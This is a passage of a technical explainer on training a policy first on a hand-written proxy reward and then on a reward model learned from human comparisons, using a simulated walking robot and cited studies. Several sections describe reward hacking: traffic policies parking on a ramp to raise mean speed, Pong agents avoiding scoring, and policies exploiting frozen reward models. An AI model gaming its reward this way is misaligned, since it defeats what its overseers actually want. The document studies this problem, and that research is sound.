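# Training on a Hand-Written Reward First, Then on Human Preferences

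## The two-stage pipeline and the argument for it

Training on a hand-written reward first and on human preferences second is a way to teach a machine-learning system a task whose goal people can recognise but cannot fully write down. In the first stage, the system practises against a simple scoring formula. In the second, its designers replace the formula with a neural network they have trained on human judgements. Both stages use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

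Walker, a simulated robot, illustrates the parts of the pipeline. It has a torso and legs that move in a vertical plane, and it comes from *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a collection of simulated bodies on which researchers test learning algorithms. At every time step the simulator supplies 24 numbers describing the body, and a neural network returns 6 numbers that drive the joints. That network is the *policy*, the system's rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over responses to a prompt. An untrained Walker policy sends the joints more or less random commands, so the robot falls over.

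To make Walker walk, Tassa and colleagues reward an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. A simplified version of their formula is

$$r_{\text{proxy}} = w_1 \times \text{forward speed} + w_2 \times \text{uprightness},$$

where the designer picks the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Hand-written rewards often take this form, a weighted sum of features of the robot's state, as *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes.

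Now suppose that Walker will be used in someone's home, and its owners want it to walk smoothly and quietly. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (Watanabe, Miki and colleagues, 2025) reports that loud footsteps are one of the main concerns of people who own aibo, Sony's robot dog. The formula above doesn't measure noise, so a policy that stamps across the room scores better than one that walks quietly but slightly slower.

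The formula is therefore a *proxy reward*, a simple function written by hand to stand in for the *true reward*, which is what the people overseeing training actually want. Nobody ever writes the true reward down in full. In simulations, researchers usually replace the overseer with a hidden score and generate the judgements from that. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give an exact condition for a proxy being wrong. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the total true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. The proxy is misspecified if

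$$J_r(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_r(\pi^*_{r}),$$

that is, if the best policy by the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy by the true reward. The condition depends on where optimisation leads. A formula can rank most behaviours sensibly and still fail it, because the one behaviour it overrates is the one that training finds. *Reward hacking* is the name for scoring highly on the reward in use while doing badly by the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of cars trained to maximise average speed as a stand-in for good traffic flow, which could end up blocking motorway on-ramps.

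### From comparisons to a reward model

Walker's owners could not write a formula for a pleasant gait, but they could make a *comparison* by watching two short clips and saying which gait they preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people gave much more consistent answers that way. But people can only compare what they perceive. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large joint torques, and the paper's appendix explains that the researchers removed those penalties because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Similarly, Walker's owners would learn little about noise from silent video.

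A pile of comparisons is not yet a reward. The bridge between them is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical assumption about how people choose. It holds that each clip has an underlying reward, and that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between the two:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

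If two clips have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better clip's chance rises to 73% when the rewards differ by 1, and to 95% when they differ by 3.

In an invented example for Walker, clip A shows a fast, heavy-footed gait with a speed term of 1.2 and an uprightness term of 0.9, so its proxy score is 2.1. Clip B shows a softer gait with a speed term of 1.0 and the same uprightness term, so it scores 1.9. The owners' true reward also subtracts a penalty for the force of each footfall, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which leaves A with 1.3 and B with 1.7. The proxy ranks A first, but the owners slightly prefer B. The clips' true rewards differ by 0.4, so under the Bradley-Terry model the owners pick B about 60% of the time.

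A *reward model* is a neural network that takes in behaviour and puts out a score, and its designers train it so that its scores predict the comparisons. For each one they compute the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(\text{preferred}) - \hat r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

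If the reward model starts out with the proxy's scores, it gives B a 45% chance of being chosen, and when an owner picks B the loss is 0.80. With the true scores the loss would be 0.51. Training raises B's score relative to the other clip's by an amount proportional to the model's error, here 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so a choice that the model predicts with 99% confidence hardly changes the scores. Over many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each clip. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward, and the zero point is arbitrary, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

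Once the reward model exists, a reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy on its scores. The danger is that the policy wanders into behaviour unlike anything the judges saw, where the scores mean little. A common guard is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from a fixed *reference policy*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted this charge from the reward model's score $\hat r$, so that a language model earned

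$$\text{score after penalty} = \hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the price of departure. A response whose probability has not changed costs nothing. One that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3$\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the difference in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and also to keep its text coherent and on topic, which their judges were not asked to assess. Robotics researchers have borrowed it: *FDPP* (2025) applies a KL penalty so that a robot policy adapts to people's preferences without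 losing its ability to do the original task.

### The pipeline

For Walker, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. **Write the proxy.** The designer writes down forward speed plus uprightness and picks the weights.
2. **Train on it.** A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the proxy reward until Walker walks reliably. This is the *proxy stage*.
3. **Sample pairs.** The designer runs the policy many times, cuts the recordings into short clips and pairs them up.
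4. **Collect comparisons.** The owners watch each pair and choose the gait they prefer.
5. **Fit the reward model.** The designer trains a network on the comparisons with the cross-entropy loss.
6. **Switch rewards.** The designer removes the proxy and goes on training the same policy, from the parameters it already has, on the reward model's scores. This is the *preference stage*, and it may include a KL penalty.
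7. **Repeat.** As the gait changes, the designer returns to step 3 with fresh clips, updates the reward model and continues.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, did something close to this with simulated robot hands. Hand-written task rewards had taught the hands to throw, catch and open bottles, but with twisted fingers and other poses no person would adopt. The researchers first trained policies on the task reward alone, for 20,000 episodes each, so that people would have behaviours to compare. They watched the results and kept only the policies that completed the task, dropping three of the twenty tasks as too hard. They also added a term to make the policies differ more, since training from different random starting points tended to produce the same few ways of moving. Five people then made 1,000 comparisons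 per round, at 10 to 20 seconds each, judging which hand moved more like a human one. After four rounds of fine-tuning, the rate at which judges preferred the new policies to the originals had improved by 22.3%. Unlike the pipeline described here, the method kept the task reward throughout and added the learned reward to it.

### Where the idea came from

The preference stage was developed first, without a proxy stage before it. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. The policy acted in its environment and trained on the current reward model; people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its recent behaviour; and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. A judge could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. To allow for human error, the researchers assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time.

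Training started from a randomly initialised policy, and on the simulated robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed clips from that policy. Even so, training on 700 human comparisons came close to matching training on the real reward on all eight tasks, although the human-feedback results were single runs. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. These results are evidence against any general claim that preference training needs a skilled starting policy.

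In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) describe two problems with learning from human preferences when the policy starts untrained. A policy that explores at random visits few kinds of situation, so its clips look alike and the judge cannot convey much by choosing between them. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. The researchers therefore trained the policy to imitate a human expert's play before any judging, writing that pretraining "is necessary to elicit preferences for the reward model".

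Ibarz and colleagues tested the remedy on nine Atari video games, mostly with simulated judges that applied the game's own score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration before the player scores any points, comparisons alone produced no progress. In Q\*bert, a policy trained with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons beat one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. In most of the other games the demonstrations made no significant difference, and in Enduro, a racing game, they hurt performance, which Ibarz and colleagues attributed to the expert's rather poor driving. Enduro looks like a case of a bad first stage spoiling the final policy, but the evidence is ambiguous because the training procedure kept the expert's moves in memory and continued to push the policy towards them during the preference stage.

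Both teams also learned that people must keep comparing behaviour throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and played endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on frozen reward models. In three games the policies exploited loopholes in those models, and the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed. Fresh comparisons let people mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, which is why the pipeline includes step 7.

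### Neighbouring methods

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes examples of successful behaviour as the most common way to initialise preference training. These demonstrations serve the same purpose as a proxy stage, but they require someone who can perform the task, and a person cannot easily show a machine with an unfamiliar body how to move. A proxy reward requires only a formula. A policy trained on demonstrations picks up the demonstrator's habits, while one trained on a proxy learns whatever behaviour the formula rewards too highly.

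Other methods keep the hand-written reward permanently and add human judgement to it. Besides Ding and colleagues, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains robots on a task reward combined with a learned human one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use comparisons to repair the proxy. They write the reward as $r_{\text{proxy}} + g$, where $g$ is a learned correction, and they steer $g$ towards lowering the score of behaviour that the proxy overrated. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, this took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Their result is a challenge to the two-stage pipeline, because discarding a mostly correct formula means people have to teach its good parts again. The advantage of discarding it is that the final reward contains no hand-written term that could be wrong.

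Language models go through a process that looks similar. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of a large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers written by people, before training it on comparisons. By then the model writes well enough for people to judge its responses, just as Walker can walk by the time its owners see it. But both early steps train the model to reproduce text, not to maximise a hand-written reward. A true proxy stage for a language model would maximise a hand-written score, such as the number of words a summary shares with a reference summary.

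### The three premises

The case for the pipeline begins with the claim that a reward model learns little from comparisons of unskilled behaviour. It might learn from two clips of Walker collapsing that falling forwards is better than falling backwards, but it can't learn anything about footsteps, because neither clip contains any. The problem is *coverage*, meaning how much probability a policy gives to the behaviours that a better policy would choose. An untrained Walker almost never takes a soft step, so its owners rarely get the chance to approve of one. Comparisons were enough to teach a robot to backflip from scratch but not to build the skills needed in Montezuma's Revenge, so how far the claim holds must depend on the task.

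The argument also assumes that a rough reward produces skilled candidates with little effort. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that for many tasks a person can readily write a proxy that reflects the goal, even if a policy could exploit it. The work on aibo gives some support for putting the easy goal first. When Watanabe and colleagues trained the robot without stages, training either failed to converge or taught it to keep quiet by standing still. They then let it learn to walk under light noise penalties, and raised the penalty on foot impact fivefold once it could follow speed commands. The final policy's feet hit the ground at 0.12 metres per second in simulation, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary walking policy, but it handled slopes worse than all the other controllers. Both stages used hand-written rewards, so the experiment supports the order of training but does not test the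 use of comparisons. Candidates can also come from other sources. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025) has a language model write several reward functions for a four-legged robot and asks people to compare the results, with as few as four questions. *PEBBLE* (2021) has the policy explore varied situations before it receives any reward.

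Finally, the argument assumes that replacing the rough reward removes its errors. But the switch replaces only the reward. The policy keeps the parameters it learned in the proxy stage, and it produces all the first clips the owners judge. The old errors may still fade, because training now depends on the reward model alone, and if the owners dislike stamping, their comparisons will lower the score for stamping. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the advantages of learning from human feedback that it can reduce reward hacking relative to hand-written proxies. An experiment can test whether the errors fade by measuring the *carry-over*, which is the difference that the proxy stage makes to the final policy, compared with running the same preference stage from another starting point. For Walker, that would mean training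 one robot on the proxy and another on demonstrations, giving both the same preference stage, and listening to how each walks.

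## What makes two behaviours worth comparing

The case for the pipeline starts from the claim that comparisons of unskilled behaviour carry little information. One way to check this is to calculate the *Fisher information* in a comparison, which measures how much precision the comparison adds to an estimate of something unknown. The formula is short if the true reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features of the clip.

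### The information in one comparison

Let $\phi(A)$ be the list of clip A's features, such as its speed and uprightness, and let $w$ be the list of weights that the overseers place on those features, which nobody knows at the start. The clip's reward is $w \cdot \phi(A)$, each feature times its weight, added up. If $\Delta\phi = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$ is the difference between two clips' features, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of choosing A as

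$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \Delta\phi).$$

Let $y$ be 1 if the overseer picks A and 0 if the overseer picks B. The logarithm of the answer's probability is $y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to the weights works out as $(y-p)\,\Delta\phi$. Fisher information is the average square of this slope or, for a list of weights, the average of its outer product with itself. Since $y$ is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability $p$, the average of $(y-p)^2$ is its variance, $p(1-p)$. The information in one comparison is therefore

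$$\mathcal{I} = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}.$$

The outer product $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$ is a square table with a row and a column for every feature, and its diagonal holds the squared differences. The information from separate comparisons can be added together. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) explains that the inverse of this total approximates the spread of error in the estimated weights when there are many comparisons. A weight with little information behind it therefore has a wide margin of error.

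The table below applies the formula to three pairs of Walker clips, using the owners' weights of 1 for speed, 1 for uprightness and −1 for footfall force. The top row shows the two gaits from the earlier example.

| Pair | Difference in speed, uprightness, footfall force | Chance of the likelier choice | $p(1-p)$ | Information on speed | Information on footfall force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-footed gait and softer gait | 0.2, 0, 0.6 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.0096 | 0.0865 |
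| Two flailing robots | 0.02, 0.05, 0 | 52% | 0.250 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Fast, heavy gait and slow, soft gait | 0.8, 0, 0.8 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The owners are almost evenly split between the two clips of flailing robots, but the robots hardly differ in speed and neither takes a step, so no number of such comparisons would reveal what the owners think of footfalls. The clips must differ in something that matters, as well as being hard to choose between. Real untrained policies behave much like this invented pair. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, collected behaviour from random policies on simulated robots and found that most of it earned a true reward close to zero.

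A comparison also provides little information when the answer is easy to predict. If the owners would choose one clip 99% of the time, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an even choice. For the same feature difference, it takes about 25 such comparisons to provide as much information as one even choice. Shen and Sun compare this to a chess champion playing a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

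Lopsided pairs can still be informative, because they usually have large feature differences, which enter the formula squared. With a single feature of weight 1, the information is highest when one clip wins about 92% of the time, and at 99% it is still almost half the peak. But this information is about the overall size of the weights, which affects how decisively the owners choose, not which gait they like best. To learn how the owners trade speed against noise, the designer needs clips that differ a lot in both but are each chosen about half the time, like the pair in the bottom row. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), which studies how robots can learn from people's rankings, derives a similar rule. A good pair has equal rewards by the current estimate, so the answer is hard to predict, but very different features, so the person can be sure of the choice.

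Even the pair in the bottom row tests only whether a gain of 0.8 in speed is worth an extra 0.8 in footfall force. It doesn't test uprightness at all, so the designer needs many pairs whose differences point in different directions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for linear rewards, where the ease of learning depends on the spread of feature differences across all the comparisons.

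### Does choosing better pairs help in practice?

Shen and Sun's team tested the formula by using it to decide which pairs of language model responses to label. They compared eight selection methods on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing reward models in place of human judges. The most accurate and stable methods maximised the determinant of the information matrix, which favours both varied features and uncertain outcomes. Picking only the most uncertain pairs did worse, as did picking only the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Neural reward models are not linear in their inputs, so the team applied the formula to the last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of learned features. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

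Choosing pairs carefully can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a simulated human-robot system, it took 958 randomly chosen comparisons to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%. Choosing pairs by how much information they should yield cut this to 563, and a method called Boundary Lookahead cut it to 413, saving about 18 hours of human experimentation. However, the advantage of choosing by expected information shrank as the number of features grew, and with the most features it needed more comparisons than random choice.

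Better-chosen comparisons should also lead to a better final policy. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove this for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They show that the choice of pairs affects the final policy's shortfall through a single information matrix. Since responses cost far less than human labels, they recommend generating a large pool of responses to each prompt and having people label only the most informative pairs. The same reasoning applies to Walker, which can produce clips all night unattended. In both cases, the selected pairs can only be as informative as the best ones in the pool.

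### Competent and varied candidates

The formula does not include competence. If the true reward were exactly linear, we could learn the weight the owners put on impact just as well by comparing a robot that thrashes hard against the floor with one that thrashes gently as by comparing two walking robots, and the same weight would apply to walking. This may partly explain why a simulated robot could learn to backflip from comparisons alone, since even clumsy jumps differ in height and rotation.

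Competence matters for two other reasons. Many features, such as stride length, vary only once the robot can walk. And a neural reward model trained on thrashing may give unreliable scores to walking, so the comparisons need to show behaviour close to what the policy will do next. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence for this from a simple task where an agent moves across a square to a goal. A standard method picked the clips on which several reward models disagreed most. These clips mostly came from places that the current policy no longer visited, so the answers improved the reward model where it made little difference. Choosing only from recent behaviour made learning faster.

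A proxy stage can make the candidates competent, but it can also remove the differences between them. Suppose it leaves every candidate Walker equally fast and equally jerky. No pair then differs in jerkiness, so even if the owners hate it, their comparisons can't reveal that they would prefer smoother movement. Real hand-written rewards can cause a similar problem. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, a Walker trained on the standard reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. If every candidate walked that way, no comparison could show that people prefer walking on two legs.

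Even a partial loss of variety means the owners must make more comparisons. When the designer pairs clips at random, the average squared difference in a feature is twice that feature's variance across the candidates. Halving the spread of jerkiness therefore cuts the information about it to a quarter, and the owners need four times as many comparisons to reach the same precision. The loss matters least for speed and uprightness, which the designer already knew to be good, and most for the qualities the proxy left out.

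The designer has three obvious ways to keep the candidates varied:

- **Several random seeds.** The designer repeats the proxy stage from different random starting points. This needs no new ideas, but the runs may converge on the same gait, as they tended to do with the robot hands.
- **Several proxies.** One Walker can train for top speed, another for a slow walk, and another under a rough penalty on sudden movements. This creates the trade-offs that make comparisons informative, though only along features that the designer thinks of.
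- **Earlier checkpoints.** Saved copies of the policy from earlier in training cost nothing. They tend to differ from the final policy in skill, however, so the better clip is often obvious.

The case for these methods rests on the formula, not on an experiment that compares them. Hu and Li's team found that performance on simulated walking tasks fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the whole history of training instead of only from recent behaviour. Checkpoints from shortly before the end of the proxy stage are therefore safer than very early ones.

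With a varied pool, the designer can choose comparisons that target what the proxy left out. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does this for robots whose reward is only partly specified. It chooses the pair expected to reveal most about the unknown weights, so it tends to pick clips that differ in the features still to be learned. For Walker, these would be pairs with similar speed but very different smoothness.

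### Getting useful clips without a proxy

If early comparisons fail for lack of variety, a designer could seek variety directly. *PEBBLE* does so with an exploration stage before any comparisons. During this stage the policy earns the reward

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s$ is the robot's current state and $s^{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states in memory. A posture unlike any that the robot has tried before earns a high reward, and a familiar one earns little. After 10,000 time steps of this, the comparisons begin.

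The researchers tested the exploration stage on a four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge and ten runs. Adding it made the robot learn faster and perform better at the end of training, even though the system already updated the rewards of stored experience whenever the reward model changed. Exploration also helped their version of the original method for learning from human preferences on two of the three walking and running tasks. These results support the claim that random behaviour is poor material for comparison. They don't show that a proxy is the best replacement, because exploration uses no information about the task.

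Muslimani and Taylor's remedy is to spend no human effort on behaviour that everyone knows is bad. They took 50,000 time steps from a random policy, gave each one the lowest possible reward, zero, and trained the reward model on these labels before asking for any comparisons. They then put the same data into the policy's memory and let the policy practise briefly, so that the judge's first clips would show something new. The labels are slightly wrong, because some random movements deserve more than zero, but the error is small for behaviour this poor. The labels teach the reward model that flailing is bad, which a person would otherwise have to teach through lopsided comparisons.

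The researchers added this step to three existing methods, all in the *PEBBLE* family, and tested them on nine simulated tasks. Learning improved significantly in 15 of the 27 combinations of method and task, and did not change significantly in the other 12. With a simulated judge and five runs per combination, the tests could have missed small effects in either direction, but 15 improvements are far more than chance would produce. Performance dropped when the researchers trained the reward model on random numbers instead of recorded movements.

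One of their follow-up experiments resembles a proxy stage. It used data from policies partly trained on a related task, for example a Walker learning to stand when the goal was to walk. This helped on two of three tasks. But the researchers used the partly trained behaviour only as an example of what to score low, whereas a proxy stage would have used it as the starting point for the new skill.

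With both remedies, people may still be unable to tell two clips apart. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, had human judges label 60 pairs at each of several differences in true reward. The smaller the difference, the less often the labels matched the truth. The Bradley-Terry model predicts some of this, since it gives two clips nearly equal chances of being chosen when their rewards are close. Inattention makes it worse. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward difference by an attention factor $a$ before calculating the choice probability, and the information about that difference then becomes $a^2 p(1-p)$. Halving attention therefore reduces the most information that one answer can carry to a quarter. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone is risky because seeking disagreement between reward models tends to select clips with similar rewards, and these often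 look alike.

Mu and Luan have the robot learn a set of distinct skills before the comparisons begin. The policy receives a code $z$ along with the robot's state, and during practice it gets a reward when the code can be identified from the resulting states. One code might make the robot roll and another make it hop. The method then chooses pairs of behaviours from different skills, using a score that combines the estimated difference in reward between the skills with the reward model's uncertainty about the pair.

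To test the selection, the researchers used a simulated judge that answers at random when two runs have nearly equal rewards. On a running task for Walker, the judge could tell apart 46% of the pairs chosen by the skill-based method, against 24% for the disagreement method. The gain was much smaller for the four-legged robot, from 25% to 29% when running and from 36% to 38% when walking. In a separate test on the running four-legged robot, practising skills also improved final performance, but the comparison was with no practice. Skill practice took 500,000 to 1 million time steps, while the researchers gave *PEBBLE*'s exploration 9,000, so the longer practice could explain some of the method's advantage over *PEBBLE*.

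The remedies ask for different things:

| Source of early clips | What it needs that a proxy stage does not | What a proxy stage needs that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration (*PEBBLE*) | A measure of distance between states that reflects real differences in behaviour | A formula for the rough goal |
| Poor data with low labels (Muslimani and Taylor) | A stock of behaviour known to be bad, and the lowest possible reward | A description of good behaviour |
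| Distinct skills (Mu and colleagues) | A method for discovering skills, and long practice at them | A formula for the rough goal, and some further way to make the candidates differ |

The advantage of a proxy is that it directs practice towards the task. This should matter most when only a few of the many possible behaviours are competent, as with a robot hand that must catch a ball. Exploration could fill the robot's memory with unusual hand positions without ever producing a catch. For simpler bodies, the alternatives look attractive because they give variety without a hand-written goal that might bias it. None of these three experiments compared the alternatives with a proxy stage, so they do not show which source gives better clips for a fixed number of comparisons.

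### When an imperfect reward improves coverage

A proxy points practice towards the designer's formula, and the formula is wrong in places. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, identify conditions under which an imperfect reward still leads to useful comparisons. They measure how well a policy $\pi$ covers the best policy $\pi^*$ with the coefficient

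$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts $x$. It equals 1 if the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ neglects the responses that $\pi^*$ favours. Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, and the best policy gives one of them 90% of the time while $\pi$ gives it 9% of the time. The coefficient is then about 9. In a known bound on learning from a fixed set of comparisons, the final shortfall is proportional to this coefficient divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. By that bound, coverage nine times worse calls for 81 times as many comparisons.

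The central result is that a policy's coverage cannot be very bad if its performance is good:

$$C(\pi) \le 1 + \kappa\!\left(e^{2R/\beta}\right)\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad \kappa(u) = \frac{(u-1)^2}{u - 1 - \log u}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward minus the KL penalty, $\beta$ is the coefficient of that penalty, and $R$ is the largest possible reward. The numerator $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$ is how far the policy $\pi$ falls short of $\pi^*$. If training on an imperfect reward reduces this shortfall, the upper bound on $C(\pi)$ also falls, and the policy becomes a better source of responses to compare.

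Good performance guarantees coverage because of the KL penalty. With the penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so it keeps some probability on everything the reference policy might produce. A policy that always gives the same response incurs a large penalty and cannot come close to the best. The guarantee fails without the penalty, as in Huang and Li's counterexample, where one option has reward $R$ and several others have slightly lower rewards. A policy that always picks one of the others loses almost no reward, but it never picks the best option, so its coverage coefficient is infinite.

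The proof also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and $R$, that the set of policies considered contains the best one, and that no policy in the set differs from the reference policy by more than rewards in that range could produce. The algorithms based on the result assume that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each episode consists of one prompt and one response, which fits a language model better than a robot, whose actions each change the situation it faces next.

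The strength of the guarantee depends on $\beta$. For $R = 1$ and a shortfall of 0.1, the coefficient is at most 1.9 when $\beta = 1$, but the limit rises to about 485 million when $\beta = 0.1$, which is no better than the assumptions about rewards and policies already imply. In general, the guarantee is useful only when the shortfall is small compared with $\beta$. It also applies only to policies trained on the proxy with the same KL penalty and reference policy. A Walker trained to maximise speed with no penalty may learn a single rigid gait, and its coverage is not guaranteed.

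Huang and Li's team tried the idea on an 80-million-parameter language model trained to summarise news articles, with a larger reward model in place of a human judge. The imperfect rewards included ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and the probabilities that two larger language models assigned to each summary. At each step the algorithm estimated which policy's summaries would most often beat those of the model being trained, and collected comparisons on that policy's output. After three rounds, the reward model rated the resulting model's summaries above those of a model trained without any imperfect rewards 54.0% of the time (± 1.2 points).

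The gain is modest, and it depended on choosing the right imperfect reward. In 53.3% of comparisons, the judge also preferred the model to a version that had relied on ROUGE alone, but the model only matched a version that had relied on the best of the larger language models. By the third round the algorithm had stopped using the imperfect rewards, because the model in training had become better than the policies trained on them. Those policies had only supplied summaries to compare. The model started from the reference policy, so it gained from the imperfect rewards without inheriting the parameters of a policy trained on them, unlike Walker in the two-stage pipeline.

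## How good the hand-written reward has to be

A rough reward only helps if it is quicker to write than a good one, and a formula written quickly will be wrong somewhere. It can be much less accurate if it only has to get the robot standing than if it has to produce the robot's final behavior.

### What designers write

For a robot arm that has to reach a cup, the simplest proxy is the negative distance between hand and cup. Every centimetre of progress raises the score, so even random movements give the policy some indication of which way to go. Most proxies add a few more terms. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward was

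$$r_{\text{proxy}} = 0.5\,v_{\text{circle}} - 3\,d_{\text{plane}} - \sum_i \gamma_i\,c_i,$$

where $v_{\text{circle}}$ is the drone's speed along a target circle, up to a maximum, $d_{\text{plane}}$ is its distance from the plane of that circle, and each $c_i$ penalises jerky commands to one of the controls, with a weight $\gamma_i$ of 0.008 or less.

A designer can predict a lot from such a formula before training. If positions are in metres and speeds in metres per second, drifting one metre out of the plane lowers the reward as much as flying 6 metres per second slower. The designer can also log each term separately during training to see where the score comes from, and can correct a fault by changing one number. A neural reward model has no such terms to log or adjust.

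In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this advantage to develop eight checks for hand-written rewards. In one, the designer takes two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way and checks whether the formula ranks them that way too. Seven of nine published driving rewards gave a crash a higher score than staying parked. Experts had written these formulas, so being able to read a reward doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice its flaws.

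Another check is whether any terms reward a way of driving instead of a result. Of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 had such terms. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Standard textbook advice is to reward outcomes, and Sutton and Barto add that knowledge about how to behave belongs in the initial policy. A proxy stage puts it there, because these terms shape the policy that enters the preference stage and the designer then removes them from the reward. A lane-change penalty is therefore easier to defend in a proxy than in a final reward, as long as the preference stage can undo the habit of staying in lane.

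### Three kinds of mistake

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted the ways a proxy can differ from the true reward into three kinds. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained networks of increasing size on each proxy and measured the true reward.

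| Kind of mistake | Example from traffic control | Equivalent for Walker | Proxies where true reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Speed counts too much compared with uprightness | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong features | Mean speed in place of commuting time | No term for footfall noise | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Noise measured only on carpet | 1 of 1 |

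Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of error, but it makes sense that wrong weights would often do less harm than other errors, since a formula with the right features still gives some credit for everything that matters.

The mean-speed proxy shows how a reasonable feature can reward the wrong behaviour. In the simulation, cars join a highway from an on-ramp, and the policy controls a few of the vehicles. The true goal is a short average commute. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and kept it there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 drive at 28 metres per second, the mean speed is 28. If it stays on the ramp and the other 20 drive at 30, the mean rises to about 28.6, even though the parked car never completes its commute.

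In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size. The fall was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

### Why a sensible formula breaks under optimisation

Mean speed is a perfectly good measure of ordinary traffic. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition on this observation. They start from a *base policy*, which represents the behaviour that the designer had in mind, such as normal human driving. A formula is a correlated proxy if, over the states $s$ and actions $a$ that the base policy produces,

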